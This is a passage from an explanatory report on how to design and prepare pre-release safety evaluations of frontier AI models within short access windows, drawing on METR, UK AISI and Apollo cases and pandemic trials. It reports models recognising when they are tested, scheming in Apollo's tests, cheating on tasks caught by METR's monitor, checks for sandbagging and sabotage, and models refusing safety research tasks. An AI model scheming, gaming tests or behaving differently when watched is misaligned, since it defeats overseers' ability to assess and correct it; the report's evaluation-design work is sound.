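| Los Alamos pilot | About 3 days per attempt | – |
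| METR's research-task pilot | 8 hours of active work per participant | – |
| Amazon's planning study | Up to 1 day per participant | – |
| Propensity test with existing scenarios (UK AISI) | Under 1 week | – |
| Propensity test built from scratch (assumed figures) | 1 week | 10 weeks |

An experiment takes at least as long as each participant needs, and longer if participants can't all take part at once. If a laboratory has room for only five people at a time, 50 people doing a three-day task need 30 working days.

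Active Site's trial needed the models for less than a sixth of its total time, but it is the furthest from fitting a release window because the sessions would still take eight weeks even if everything else were prepared in advance. Once the suite exists, METR's measurement needs the model for most of its length, but it fits into two or three weeks.

### What can go faster

Computing is the easiest part to speed up, because a team can run more copies of the model at once, up to the developer's rate limit. But extra copies don't shorten a single run. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. An agent four times as fast as a person would still need 25 hours for a task that takes a person 100 hours. That is longer than the day METR's whole set of runs takes in theory.

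Software can also do more of the scoring. METR already uses it to search for cheating, although people still check what it finds. Designing experiments is harder to automate. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations in the November update useful.

The organiser who wrote for METR expects later laboratory trials to be quicker without loss of rigour, because the first team had to work out many methods as it went. Once the participants are in place, adding another model is straightforward. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but the organiser considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

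Extra staff or money can't make cells grow faster. To pass Active Site's cell-culture task, participants had to grow the cells and transfer them to fresh containers three times in a row. At Los Alamos, the first two days generally ended with an overnight wait for bacteria to grow. Human learning is just as hard to speed up. Doubling the number of beginners in a trial makes the result more precise, but each beginner still needs the same number of weeks to learn the work.

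Recruitment can start early, but participants have to commit to dates, and a developer can change its release date at short notice. Active Site needed people who were free for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks, and 81% of those it found were undergraduates. If a model is late, a trial that relies on students' summer holidays can't easily move to October.

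## Choosing a question that can be answered in the time available

An evaluator with ten working days can answer only a few questions about a new model. It can choose them by starting from the decision that the results are meant to inform. It lists the decision-maker's options, the finding that would change which one they choose, and the latest date at which that finding could still change the choice. If every possible result would lead to the same choice, the experiment can't inform that decision, though it may still be good science.

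### Working backwards from the decision

The latest date a result can be useful depends on how long each possible response takes to carry out, and it usually falls well before launch. When Gupta and colleagues found that Amazon's unreleased model materially improved radiological attack plans, the company added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content moderation. The model no longer exceeded the threshold when the test was repeated. If the finding had come two days before launch, Amazon could only have postponed the release or released the model unchanged.

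Suppose a developer plans to launch a model 15 working days after an evaluator gets access to it. The developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete more than 50% of a suite of hacking tasks. The safeguards take three days to switch on, so the developer must decide by day 12. It wants two days to read the evaluator's report, so the report is due on day 10. Before access begins, the developer and evaluator agree on a table like the one below. It uses the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true success rates that are plausible given the data.

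| Result on day 10 | What the developer does by day 12 |
|---|---|
| Above threshold: the whole interval is above 50% | Switches on the extra safeguards and launches on day 15 |
| Below threshold: the whole interval is below 50%, and the evaluator is satisfied with its elicitation | Launches on day 15 with standard safeguards |
| Inconclusive: the interval includes 50%, or the evaluator doubts its elicitation | Launches on day 15 with the extra safeguards, and removes them only if a longer test gives a result below the threshold |

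Many developers have already settled part of such a table. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, their safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. Gupta and colleagues also set a statistical rule. They counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the scoring range, both when people wrote plans from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise a plan. Without that rule, Amazon could have argued for almost any conclusion, because experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon. Only the radiological results met the rule.

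The inconclusive row is the hardest to agree on. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require a halt to development if a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its tests, including the assumption of adequate elicitation. That would give developers a strong reason to allow enough time for testing. But the paper also argues that many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified, so a strict version of the rule could stop a lot of development regardless of the test results. If an inconclusive result changes nothing, however, a developer gains by keeping the window short. Requiring temporary safeguards avoids both problems, provided the developer has ones that work.

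Anthropic had made a similar commitment before it tested Claude Opus 4.6, promising a report on sabotage risks for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Such a report is also required if a model crosses the threshold of being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A low score on a set of short research tasks would have ruled this ability out, but the model roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set, which left the question open. Anthropic then relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey, in which none of 16 employees thought the model had the ability. Because of its earlier promise, Anthropic prepared the report despite the uncertain result, but published it five days after releasing the model.

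### A rough answer now or a precise one later

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of information as the expected result of the best decision made with it minus that of the best decision made without it. A planner can compare a quick test with a slow one by calculating this value for each and subtracting the loss caused by waiting for the results.

In an example with invented figures, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. If it does, releasing it with standard safeguards would cause an expected $100 million in harm. Extra safeguards would prevent the harm but cost $15 million in lost business. Without a test, standard safeguards have an expected cost of $20 million (20% of $100 million), so the developer does better to use the extra safeguards.

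A one-week test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the ability is there. If the developer follows the result, its expected costs are:

- ability present and found: 0.2 × 0.8 × $15 million = $2.4 million
- ability present but missed: 0.2 × 0.2 × $100 million = $4 million
- ability absent but wrongly reported: 0.8 × 0.2 × $15 million = $2.4 million

The total is $8.8 million, so the rough test saves $6.2 million. A three-month test that is never wrong saves $12 million, because the developer pays for safeguards only if the ability is there, at an expected cost of $3 million. But if the release has to wait for the result, and each week of waiting costs $1 million, the rough test saves $5.2 million after a one-week delay. The three-month test, after 13 weeks, leaves the developer $1 million worse off than no test.

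The table varies only the weekly cost of delay.

| Cost of a week's delay | Net value of the one-week test | Net value of the three-month test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6.2 million | $12 million |
| $250,000 | $5.95 million | $8.75 million |
| $483,000 | $5.7 million | $5.7 million |
| $1 million | $5.2 million | –$1 million |

If delay costs less than about $483,000 a week, the developer should wait for the precise test. Above that, the rough test is the better choice. If the date can't move, as with a vote scheduled less than three months away, only the rough test can inform the decision.

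A rough test is valuable only if it can change the decision. In this example, the extra safeguards are worth adding when the chance of the dangerous ability is above 15%. A reassuring result lowers the chance from 20% to about 6%, so the developer can do without them. If the developer had started from a 50% chance, the same result would have lowered it only to 20%. That is still above 15%, so the week of testing could not have changed the decision to add the safeguards.

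The example omits an option in which the developer launches at once with the extra safeguards, runs the three-month test and removes the safeguards if the test finds nothing. If the costs of safeguards and of harm both build up evenly over a year, the first quarter costs $3.75 million and the rest of the year an expected $2.25 million. The total is $6 million, compared with $9.8 million for the one-week test, which includes the cost of its week of delay. A planner should therefore look for reversible options before trying to speed up the test.

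### What a short test can show

Safety tests often find nothing, and the number of runs determines how reassuring that is. If a model succeeds at something dangerous in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent runs is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

An evaluator that sees no successes in 59 runs can rule out a success rate above 5% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no successes would be 4.8% in 59 runs (0.95⁵⁹) and 5.1% in 58. When no run succeeds, the highest plausible rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 runs without a success, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes 2,995.

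UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no unprompted sabotage by any of four Claude models in a suite of 297 scenarios. One run of each scenario would rule out a rate above about 1% if the scenarios were independent. They probably aren't fully independent, because they vary a limited number of research motivations and methods. Even a 1% rate would matter inside a developer, where it would mean 1,000 acts of sabotage in 100,000 research tasks. More runs would lower the bound but wouldn't solve the problem that all the models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

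Repeated runs of the same task add less information than runs of new tasks. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, gives the standard formula for *n* tasks with *m* runs each:

*effective number of runs = nm ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

The divisor is the design effect. In it, ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than chance differences between runs of the same task. If ρ is 0, repeating a task adds as much information as running a new one, but if ρ is 1, a task always gives the same result and repeats add nothing.

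METR's earlier suite had 170 tasks, with six runs of each. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the 1,020 runs are equivalent to about 290 independent ones. For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is then about ±5.7 percentage points, compared with ±3.1 if all the runs were independent. With a suite of this size, the developer in the earlier example would have to treat any score between about 44% and 56% as inconclusive.

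A ρ of 0.5 is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of multi-step work with tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires models to combine facts from several documents. These values come from running models up to 64 times on the same questions.

Under the formula, adding tasks raises the effective number more than adding repeats does. Doubling METR's runs to 12 per task would add 1,020 runs but raise the effective number only from 291 to 314. Using the enlarged suite of 228 tasks, with six runs each, would add just 348 runs and raise it to 391. However, an evaluator can easily add repeats during the access window but usually has to write new tasks before the window opens.

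Repeated runs of one task provide no more information than 1/ρ independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between the runs. If ρ is 0.5, the limit is two. The same problem limits automated scoring. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Sixty independent runs without a success would rule out a 5% success rate, but if the runs come from ten tasks run six times each and ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 17 independent runs and rule out only rates above roughly 16%.

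Trials with people need a different calculation, because they compare two groups. If the success rate is *p₁* without AI and *p₂* with it, the approximate number of people needed is:

*people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% limit on the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The terms in square brackets measure the random variation in the two groups. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. Active Site had 77 and 76, enough to detect a rise from 5% to about 20% with the same power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter false-alarm limit of 0.5% for novel causal claims, which requires about 730 people per group. These sample sizes are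 for a single analysis at the end of the trial. Repeated looks at the data need stopping rules.

Graded scores can considerably reduce the number of participants needed. Suppose experts score plans from 0 to 100, scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the study aims to detect a 10-point difference. About 63 people per group are enough. Gupta and colleagues used graded scores, with 35 to 49 participants in each group for each type of weapon. They still had to invite more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants.

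Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that laboratory trials should aim for statistical power at all. They argue that people's aptitude and motivation vary too much for formal hypothesis tests, and that researchers should instead record in detail where participants succeed and where they get stuck. Their own pilot shows how easily small counts can shift. The group with AI led by three successes to one after the first attempt, but only by four to three after the second. A detailed record can help a developer decide what kinds of assistance to block, but it can't establish whether a model is above or below a threshold.

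### Narrowing the question

If the available runs or participants can't answer the original question, a narrower one may still be useful. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to specify whether a test is meant to show what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold or how it compares with other models. In one set of UK AISI hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator who can test only at the smaller budget should therefore claim only to show what the model can do at that budget.

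Comparisons between models suit short testing windows particularly well. When two models attempt the same tasks, a hard task tends to lower both scores, so differences in difficulty partly cancel out. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend statistical tests that pair the models' scores on each task.

UK AISI chose a narrow question for its three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which was whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI developer. It compared the model with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It found no sabotage, and Opus 4.6 refused 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 62% and 60% for the older models. Opus 4.6 also mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the others. This doesn't show that it recognised fewer tests, because when asked which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time,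 more often than either older model. UK AISI said that it had tried few scenarios and had tested for no risks other than sabotage of safety research. The answer was usable within those limits, and UK AISI later confirmed that it appeared to hold for the released model.

### Using a proxy

A proxy is something easier to measure that should indicate the thing of interest. In May 2024, Apollo Research built proxy tests for scheming, which measured two abilities it considered necessary for scheming: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know. Later that year it built tests of scheming itself. Its paper *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares 22 models on both sets. The easy versions of the proxy tests were somewhat useful for predicting scheming scores, but the hard versions were useless or misleading.

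The hard versions of the tasks often depended on a single unexpected insight. In one task, the model had to write an email containing a certain word while a filter blocked that word. Without a hint, even very capable models often failed to check whether something was changing their output, and scored zero. An evaluator using such a test as an early warning would have wrongly concluded that these models were far from being able to scheme. Apollo recommends measuring the relevant ability directly wherever possible.

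Proxies can also raise false alarms. If Amazon had used expert-level instructions as a proxy for material uplift, it would have flagged all four types of weapon instead of one. False alarms may be acceptable in a quick screening test, since they only lead to a longer study of the flagged areas. A missed danger is worse, because no further study follows. Before relying on a proxy, an evaluator should therefore run both the proxy and the full test on older models and count how often the proxy misses a danger that the full test finds.

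### Apollo's decision to decline

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6's alignment. In the preliminary tests described in the system card, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take a significant amount of time to develop. It stated that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

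The case for declining is that good behaviour in a test means little if the model knows it is being tested. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned. An aligned model would pass the test 99% of the time, and a misaligned one 95% of the time because it recognises the test. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment only from 10% to 9.6%, but a formal report finding no misalignment would sound much more reassuring. Redwood Research argues that this weakness is widespread, and that current evidence doesn't strongly support developers' and evaluators' claims that their alignment assessments are reliable.

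Apollo had also given a firm verdict under uncertainty when it advised Anthropic not to deploy an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that the released version schemed half as often as the checkpoint when it had no assigned goal, but about as often as the checkpoint when strongly pushed towards a goal. Apollo remained unsure whether its advice had been too cautious.

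The main argument for giving a weak answer is that the developer will decide anyway. Apollo's silence didn't delay the release of Claude Opus 4.6. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique posted on LessWrong, complains that this outcome should have caused alarm but was treated as a non-event. There is also a theoretical argument. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measures a signal's value by how much it could reduce expected losses if people used it optimally. By that measure, a free signal can't do harm, because decision-makers can always ignore it. The case for declining to answer therefore depends on expecting people to read too much into a weak answer.

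Evaluators can reduce that risk by reporting the weakness alongside the result. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5, it led the model to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, which suggests that it wasn't hiding its abilities. But OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those runs, and in none of the comparison runs. In March 2026, after reviewing Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but recommended deeper investigation of test recognition. METR had several more weeks than Apollo and could draw on Anthropic's analysis.

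Apollo was right, given its evidence, to withhold a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6's alignment, but it could have answered the narrower question of how often the model recognised its tests. Apollo Research did this for Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026, reporting the highest rate it had yet observed. Its summary for Opus 4.6 gives no rate, though one would have helped the next evaluator judge which tests were still worth running. The system card also describes no consequence of the missing assessment, beyond Anthropic's continued interest in working with Apollo. If Anthropic and Apollo had agreed in advance on an action for an inconclusive result, such as closer monitoring until Apollo could run better tests, Apollo could have influenced the release without giving a verdict.

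## Preparing an experiment before the model arrives

Apollo Research gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 partly because the experiments it needed didn't exist when the model arrived. An evaluator can't prepare for everything a new model might do, but finishing more work beforehand improves its chance of recovering if the developer replaces the checkpoint.

### The preparation checklist

The table lists what a team can finish beforehand, roughly in the order of the work.

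| Preparation | What it saves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Task suite and scoring code | Weeks of writing and debugging | Tasks are faulty, too easy or already in the model's training data |
| Human baselines | Timing people on the tasks during the window | The suite grows faster than the baselines |
| Validated automated graders | Most of the reading | The new model behaves in ways that the validation examples don't cover |
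| Scaffold | Building tools for the model to use | The new model has a different interface or needs different tools |
| Registered analysis plan | Arguments about method once results are in | The plan assumes more data than the window yields |
| Ethics approval | Weeks or months of waiting | The approval is too narrow and needs amending |
| Pool of participants | Recruitment | People drop out, or learn to use AI while they wait |
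| Security and confidentiality agreements | Negotiation during the window | The agreement omits a kind of access that the test needs |
| Computing quota | Queuing for runs | The new model uses more tokens than the last one |
| Questionnaire for the developer | Drafting questions and waiting for answers | The developer answers late, or nobody can check the answers |

A team needs tasks before it can time people on them, and an ethics board will usually want to see the analysis plan before it approves a trial. The team should raise the agreements, quota and questionnaire with the developer as early as it can, because they depend on the developer.

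Human baselines are easy to put off because a task suite can run without them. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26. These long tasks are the most informative for the strongest models.

An automated grader can save a lot of time, but the team has to measure its errors in advance. AISI has language models mark answers against criteria written by experts, and calibrates them against human experts' marks. METR's automated monitor for cheating caught 95% of a set of known cases from earlier models. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, the monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and staff confirmed cheating in 14 of them. If two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on a run, reading the 27 flagged runs takes 18 staff hours, and reading all 385 takes 257. Because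 the 95% was measured on earlier models, and a new model might cheat in a way the monitor misses, staff should also read a random sample of the unflagged runs.

A registered analysis plan is a dated document that fixes the main measure, the comparison and the rules for excluding data before anyone sees the results. Without one, analysts can choose among many defensible methods and may settle on the one with the most striking result. An early plan also lets the team write its analysis code and test it on old data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code. A team with a ten-day deadline is unlikely to make fewer coding errors than those researchers did.

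A pool of participants goes out of date quickly. The same guidelines cite interviews with 16 people who had run uplift trials, and one difficulty they described was that users' starting skills keep changing. Someone who had hardly used AI in January may be good at it by June. People assigned to the group without AI may use it anyway, which usually makes the measured uplift too small. The team should check participants' experience again just before the trial and decide beforehand how to detect unauthorised use.

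The computing quota should be large enough to repeat the whole test, and one based on the previous model's consumption could easily be too small. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any earlier evaluation. The interface had no option for requesting several answers at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action. The model gained only modestly from tokens beyond the first 5 million, but even with that limit, repeating 385 attempts in two days would take about 670,000 tokens a minute.

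### The developer questionnaire

To interpret its results, an evaluator needs some facts that only the developer knows, such as whether training suppressed an ability. METR first used a standard list of questions for the developer, which it called an assurance checklist, in its evaluation of GPT-5 in summer 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

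For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of the answers. OpenAI's assurances included the following:

- **Training:** it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- **Elicitation:** it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
- **Results:** it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main findings.
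- **Internal use:** it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

The answer about elicitation saves time because the evaluator doesn't have to search for techniques the developer has already found. An outsider could hardly establish the answers about training through two weeks of experiments. But METR did not verify any of the answers and assumed for its assessment that they were true. If any were false, better preparation by METR would not have revealed it.

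Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the public GPT-5 report leaves out the specific wording of METR's list. Another evaluator therefore can't copy the list, but the published summary is a reasonable starting point.

The questionnaire should save more time with each model, since the developer can revise its old answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated answers on key claims from an earlier questionnaire. It also supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, its coding scaffold. An evaluator can send its questions before the testing window opens and ask the developer to report only what changes afterwards.

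### Inspect and other shared software

An evaluator can use existing testing software instead of writing all of its own. In May 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, a free, open-source framework for evaluating language models. According to its documentation, Inspect has components for writing prompts, giving models tools, holding long conversations and using one model to grade another. AISI also supplies more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

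Tests of hacking or autonomous work also need a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can run code without reaching other systems. UK AISI helped US CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt the sandboxing tools it built for Inspect. Evaluators that use the same framework can exchange tasks with little conversion. But faults in shared code can cause the same errors in each evaluator's results, so agreement between two evaluators is weaker evidence if both ran the same code.

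UK AISI's engineers point out that researchers using Inspect also need somewhere to run untrusted code, computers to host models, and a way to manage and audit their requests to model providers. All of this takes time to arrange, but an evaluator can set it up before the new model arrives.

Changing the evaluation software can change the results. METR built its own framework, Vivaria, in 2023 and later moved to Inspect. When it ran five models on the same tasks in both, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, though the margins of error overlapped widely. If METR had switched just as a new model arrived, it could have mistaken a difference between frameworks for a difference between models. Evaluators should therefore change frameworks when no access window is open and rerun older models afterwards,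 as METR did.

### A full rehearsal on the previous model

In a full rehearsal, the team treats a public model as if it were new. Suppose an evaluator expects to have the next model for ten working days. It gives its team the same developer's latest public model, with a new account and a realistic rate limit. On day six, the rehearsal's organiser replaces the model with a different version and asks for a rerun. The team still has to check the results, write the report and get it through internal review by day ten.

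Running the experiment on public models beforehand provides comparison figures for the next model. UK AISI runs its automated suites on public models from time to time for this purpose.

A rehearsal can show how long a prepared study takes to start. Researchers set up ASAP, a British trial of steroids for pandemic influenza, in advance and put it on standby. *Improving readiness for recruitment through simulated trial activation* (Lim, Meakin and colleagues, 2017) describes a practice run that started at one hospital on 15 September 2015. A junior doctor who knew nothing about the trial played the patient. The treatment packs reached the hospital on day 28, and the "patient" joined the trial on day 30.

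The packs took so long partly because the person qualified to approve them was away and had no deputy. The exercise also turned up wrong contact details and outdated documents. The most serious problem was that the stock-control system required pharmacists to take the packs out of their cartons and log them one by one, which could have disturbed the random order that determined which patients got the drug. An experienced team had missed this during set-up. The exercise cost about £1,995, nine-tenths of it for staff time.

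An AI evaluator who rehearses the experiment before the model arrives might discover an expired login, a reviewer on holiday or analysis code that fails on missing data. The rehearsal won't show how the unreleased model's interface behaves, so even a well-rehearsed team should leave some time free at the start of the testing window.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, day by day

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how preparation helps when a developer changes the model during testing. OpenAI gave METR two checkpoints, then warned that the second might be faulty.

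| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 4 | METR gets access to an early checkpoint |
| Wednesday 5 | METR gets a version of it with visible reasoning, and sends OpenAI the questionnaire |
| Friday 7 | METR gets a second checkpoint, also available with visible reasoning |
| Monday 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| Tuesday 11 | METR learns that the second checkpoint counts as the final one |
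| Wednesday 12 | METR learns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint, and that it should ideally rerun its tests |
| Friday 14 | METR sends OpenAI a draft report |

The period covers nine working days, counting the first and last. The warning on the 12th cast doubt on up to three working days of results from the second checkpoint. METR sent its draft two days later. The results in the published report date from after the warning, except where the report refers to the early checkpoint. METR does not say how much of the rerun it had finished when it sent the draft, and some of the rerun may have continued until the report came out on 19 November.

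METR could rerun its tests this quickly because it had almost nothing left to build. It had 170 tasks with human completion times, code to score them and a scaffold it had refined on earlier models. Its monitor for cheating had already been validated. It had also published its evaluation of GPT-5 only three months earlier, so it had a recent comparison and a structure for the report.

Some work on the early checkpoint also remained useful. METR's staff had read many of the checkpoint's failed runs and found seven tasks with problems, such as tasks that required tools the model didn't have. Leaving those tasks out of the final analysis raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, but didn't affect METR's conclusion that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement. The questionnaire was useful too, because OpenAI had answered the most critical questions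 before the warning. Most of those answers concerned training and internal use, which a rerun wouldn't change.

METR still left out several things, including a test of OpenAI's Codex scaffold on exactly the same tasks as METR's own scaffold, which it could not run for infrastructure reasons. In a rough comparison, Codex seemed to do much worse, with an estimated time horizon of less than an hour. A setup guide like the one OpenAI later supplied for GPT-5.6 Sol might have allowed a fairer comparison.

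METR also read the model's reasoning in only 81 runs, which came from two checkpoints and were not its main test runs. It found no sign that the model was underperforming on purpose, but drew no confident conclusion from so small a sample. For its private tasks, METR requires zero data retention, which means the company running the model keeps no copy of what the evaluator sends. The versions with visible reasoning lacked this arrangement, which probably explains why METR didn't examine reasoning across the main runs. An agreement on data retention before 4 November might have allowed it to do so.

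The largest gap was that METR did not assess the model's alignment, or whether it might sabotage work inside an AI developer, though it had assessed sabotage for GPT-5. Preparing tasks in advance would not have filled this gap. METR had since found it harder to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and thought a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the developer. A ready-made task suite lets evaluators answer a familiar question quickly, so under time pressure they may choose questions their existing tasks can answer.

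### Trials prepared before an epidemic

Medical researchers have a similar problem, because an epidemic can peak before a trial has its approvals. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, a trial of steroids for critically ill patients started two or three weeks after the peak and recruited 26 of the 438 people it needed, as Lim and colleagues recount. By contrast, the results of a British telephone survey, which had funding in place from 2008, came out within weeks of the country's first two cases.

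In 2012 Britain's National Institute for Health Research funded nine studies to prepare for the next pandemic. *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers obtained permissions, arranged data collection, ran pilots where relevant, and then put the studies into "hibernation" until a pandemic began. One of the studies, ASAP, was meant to recruit its first patient within four weeks of activation and 2,200 patients in a first wave lasting about six weeks.

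The next pandemic was COVID-19 rather than influenza, but researchers adapted and activated eight of the nine studies, according to *The United Kingdom hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Thomas and colleagues, 2020). One of the eight, which collected standard data and samples from hospital patients, started on 17 January 2020, two weeks before Britain reported its first confirmed case (*Features of 20 133 UK patients in hospital with covid-19*).

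The ninth study relied on the Health Survey for England to collect blood samples, and the survey cancelled its fieldwork because of social distancing. Simpson and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that the study depended on the survey continuing during a pandemic, but they had no substitute ready.

RECOVERY, a large British trial of treatments for hospital patients with COVID-19, started even faster than the plan for ASAP. Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022), in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, give the dates:

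- **9 March 2020:** the investigators begin drafting the protocol.
- **13 March:** they submit it for ethics and regulatory approval.
- **19 March:** the first patient joins.
- **31 March:** the trial has 151 patients from 30 hospitals.
- **8 June:** recruitment ends for the steroid dexamethasone.
- **16 June:** the investigators report preliminary results for it.

The RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient ten days after its investigators started drafting the protocol. They wrote it as the epidemic arrived, so the trial was not pre-approved, but they had earlier work to draw on. Simpson and colleagues describe the dexamethasone part as effectively an adaptation of ASAP.

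RECOVERY's simplicity probably mattered as much as the earlier work. In the ASAP rehearsal, the treatment packs alone took 28 days to reach the hospital, even though the trial already had its approvals. RECOVERY used no placebo, so it didn't need matching packs in a random order. It also had simple entry criteria. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* explains that RECOVERY followed a 1980s heart-attack trial that had minimized the work of enrolling patients. Approval within six days also helped, but an ethics board may not approve an AI trial that quickly outside an emergency.

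### What carries over to AI testing

The most useful feature to copy is a protocol that lets researchers add and drop treatments within one trial. RECOVERY tested 14 treatments in adults this way in its first two years. Researchers running an AI uplift trial could get approval once for its tasks, participants and safety rules, then add each new model as another treatment. The approval should cover a class of models, with limits on what they may help participants do. Otherwise the team may need an amendment for each release. Researchers had to amend the permissions for several of the dormant influenza studies to cover COVID-19, and one study was still waiting for ethical and privacy clearance when Simpson and colleagues reported on the portfolio in 2020.

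Evaluators can also copy how RECOVERY prepared for staff absence. Two statisticians programmed the analysis independently and compared results before every meeting of the monitoring committee. This caught mistakes and let one carry on if the other fell ill. An evaluator with only one person who understands its scoring code could miss a whole testing window if that person is ill for a week.

Some features of the RECOVERY trial don't carry over to pre-release testing. An evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it, whereas patients arrive at hospitals during an epidemic whether or not a drug company cooperates. The model may also change within a week, while dexamethasone stayed the same from March to June. Finally, a task suite becomes less informative as models improve, but RECOVERY's researchers could measure deaths within 28 days in every wave of the epidemic.

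Starting a trial quickly doesn't shorten it. The RECOVERY trial recruited more than 400 patients a day at its first peak, yet recruitment for dexamethasone ended almost 12 weeks after the first patient joined. Advance approval therefore helps more when each participant needs the model for only a day or two than in a long trial like Active Site's.

### What readiness costs

*Randomised trials during a public health crisis, such as pandemic flu* (Whitham, Brittain and colleagues, 2013) reports that ASAP's organisers planned to finish setting it up by the end of 2013. It then sat idle for about six years until a pandemic began. AI evaluators have less idle time, because leading companies release frontier models every few weeks. An automated suite is in use almost constantly, but a pool of trial participants may not be. Suppose the pool and its staff cost $30,000 a month. That comes to $180,000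 per trial if the evaluator runs two trials a year, but only $60,000 if it runs six, so evaluators have a good reason to share a pool.

A study needs upkeep even while it is idle. *Conducting a randomised trial during an influenza pandemic* (Brittain, Meakin and colleagues, 2015) lists annual checks on the ASAP trial's 40 sites, contract reviews, replacement of expiring drugs and maintenance of the oversight committees. Hospital administrators regularly tried to close dormant studies because their systems had no category for them. One study had to add a second source of patient data because fewer doctors were using the record system it relied on.

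One way to keep a study ready is to run it on a small scale. A study of how family doctors decide whom to send to hospital ran in 5 to 20 practices every winter, which kept its procedures working and produced useful results on ordinary influenza. An uplift trial could likewise test each new public model with a few participants.

Task suites need maintenance as well. In the January 2026 update, METR removed 15 tasks, revised 53 and added 73. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat. The changes also affected the comparison with earlier models. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. Evaluators may be unable to repeat old runs, so they should keep full records of them.

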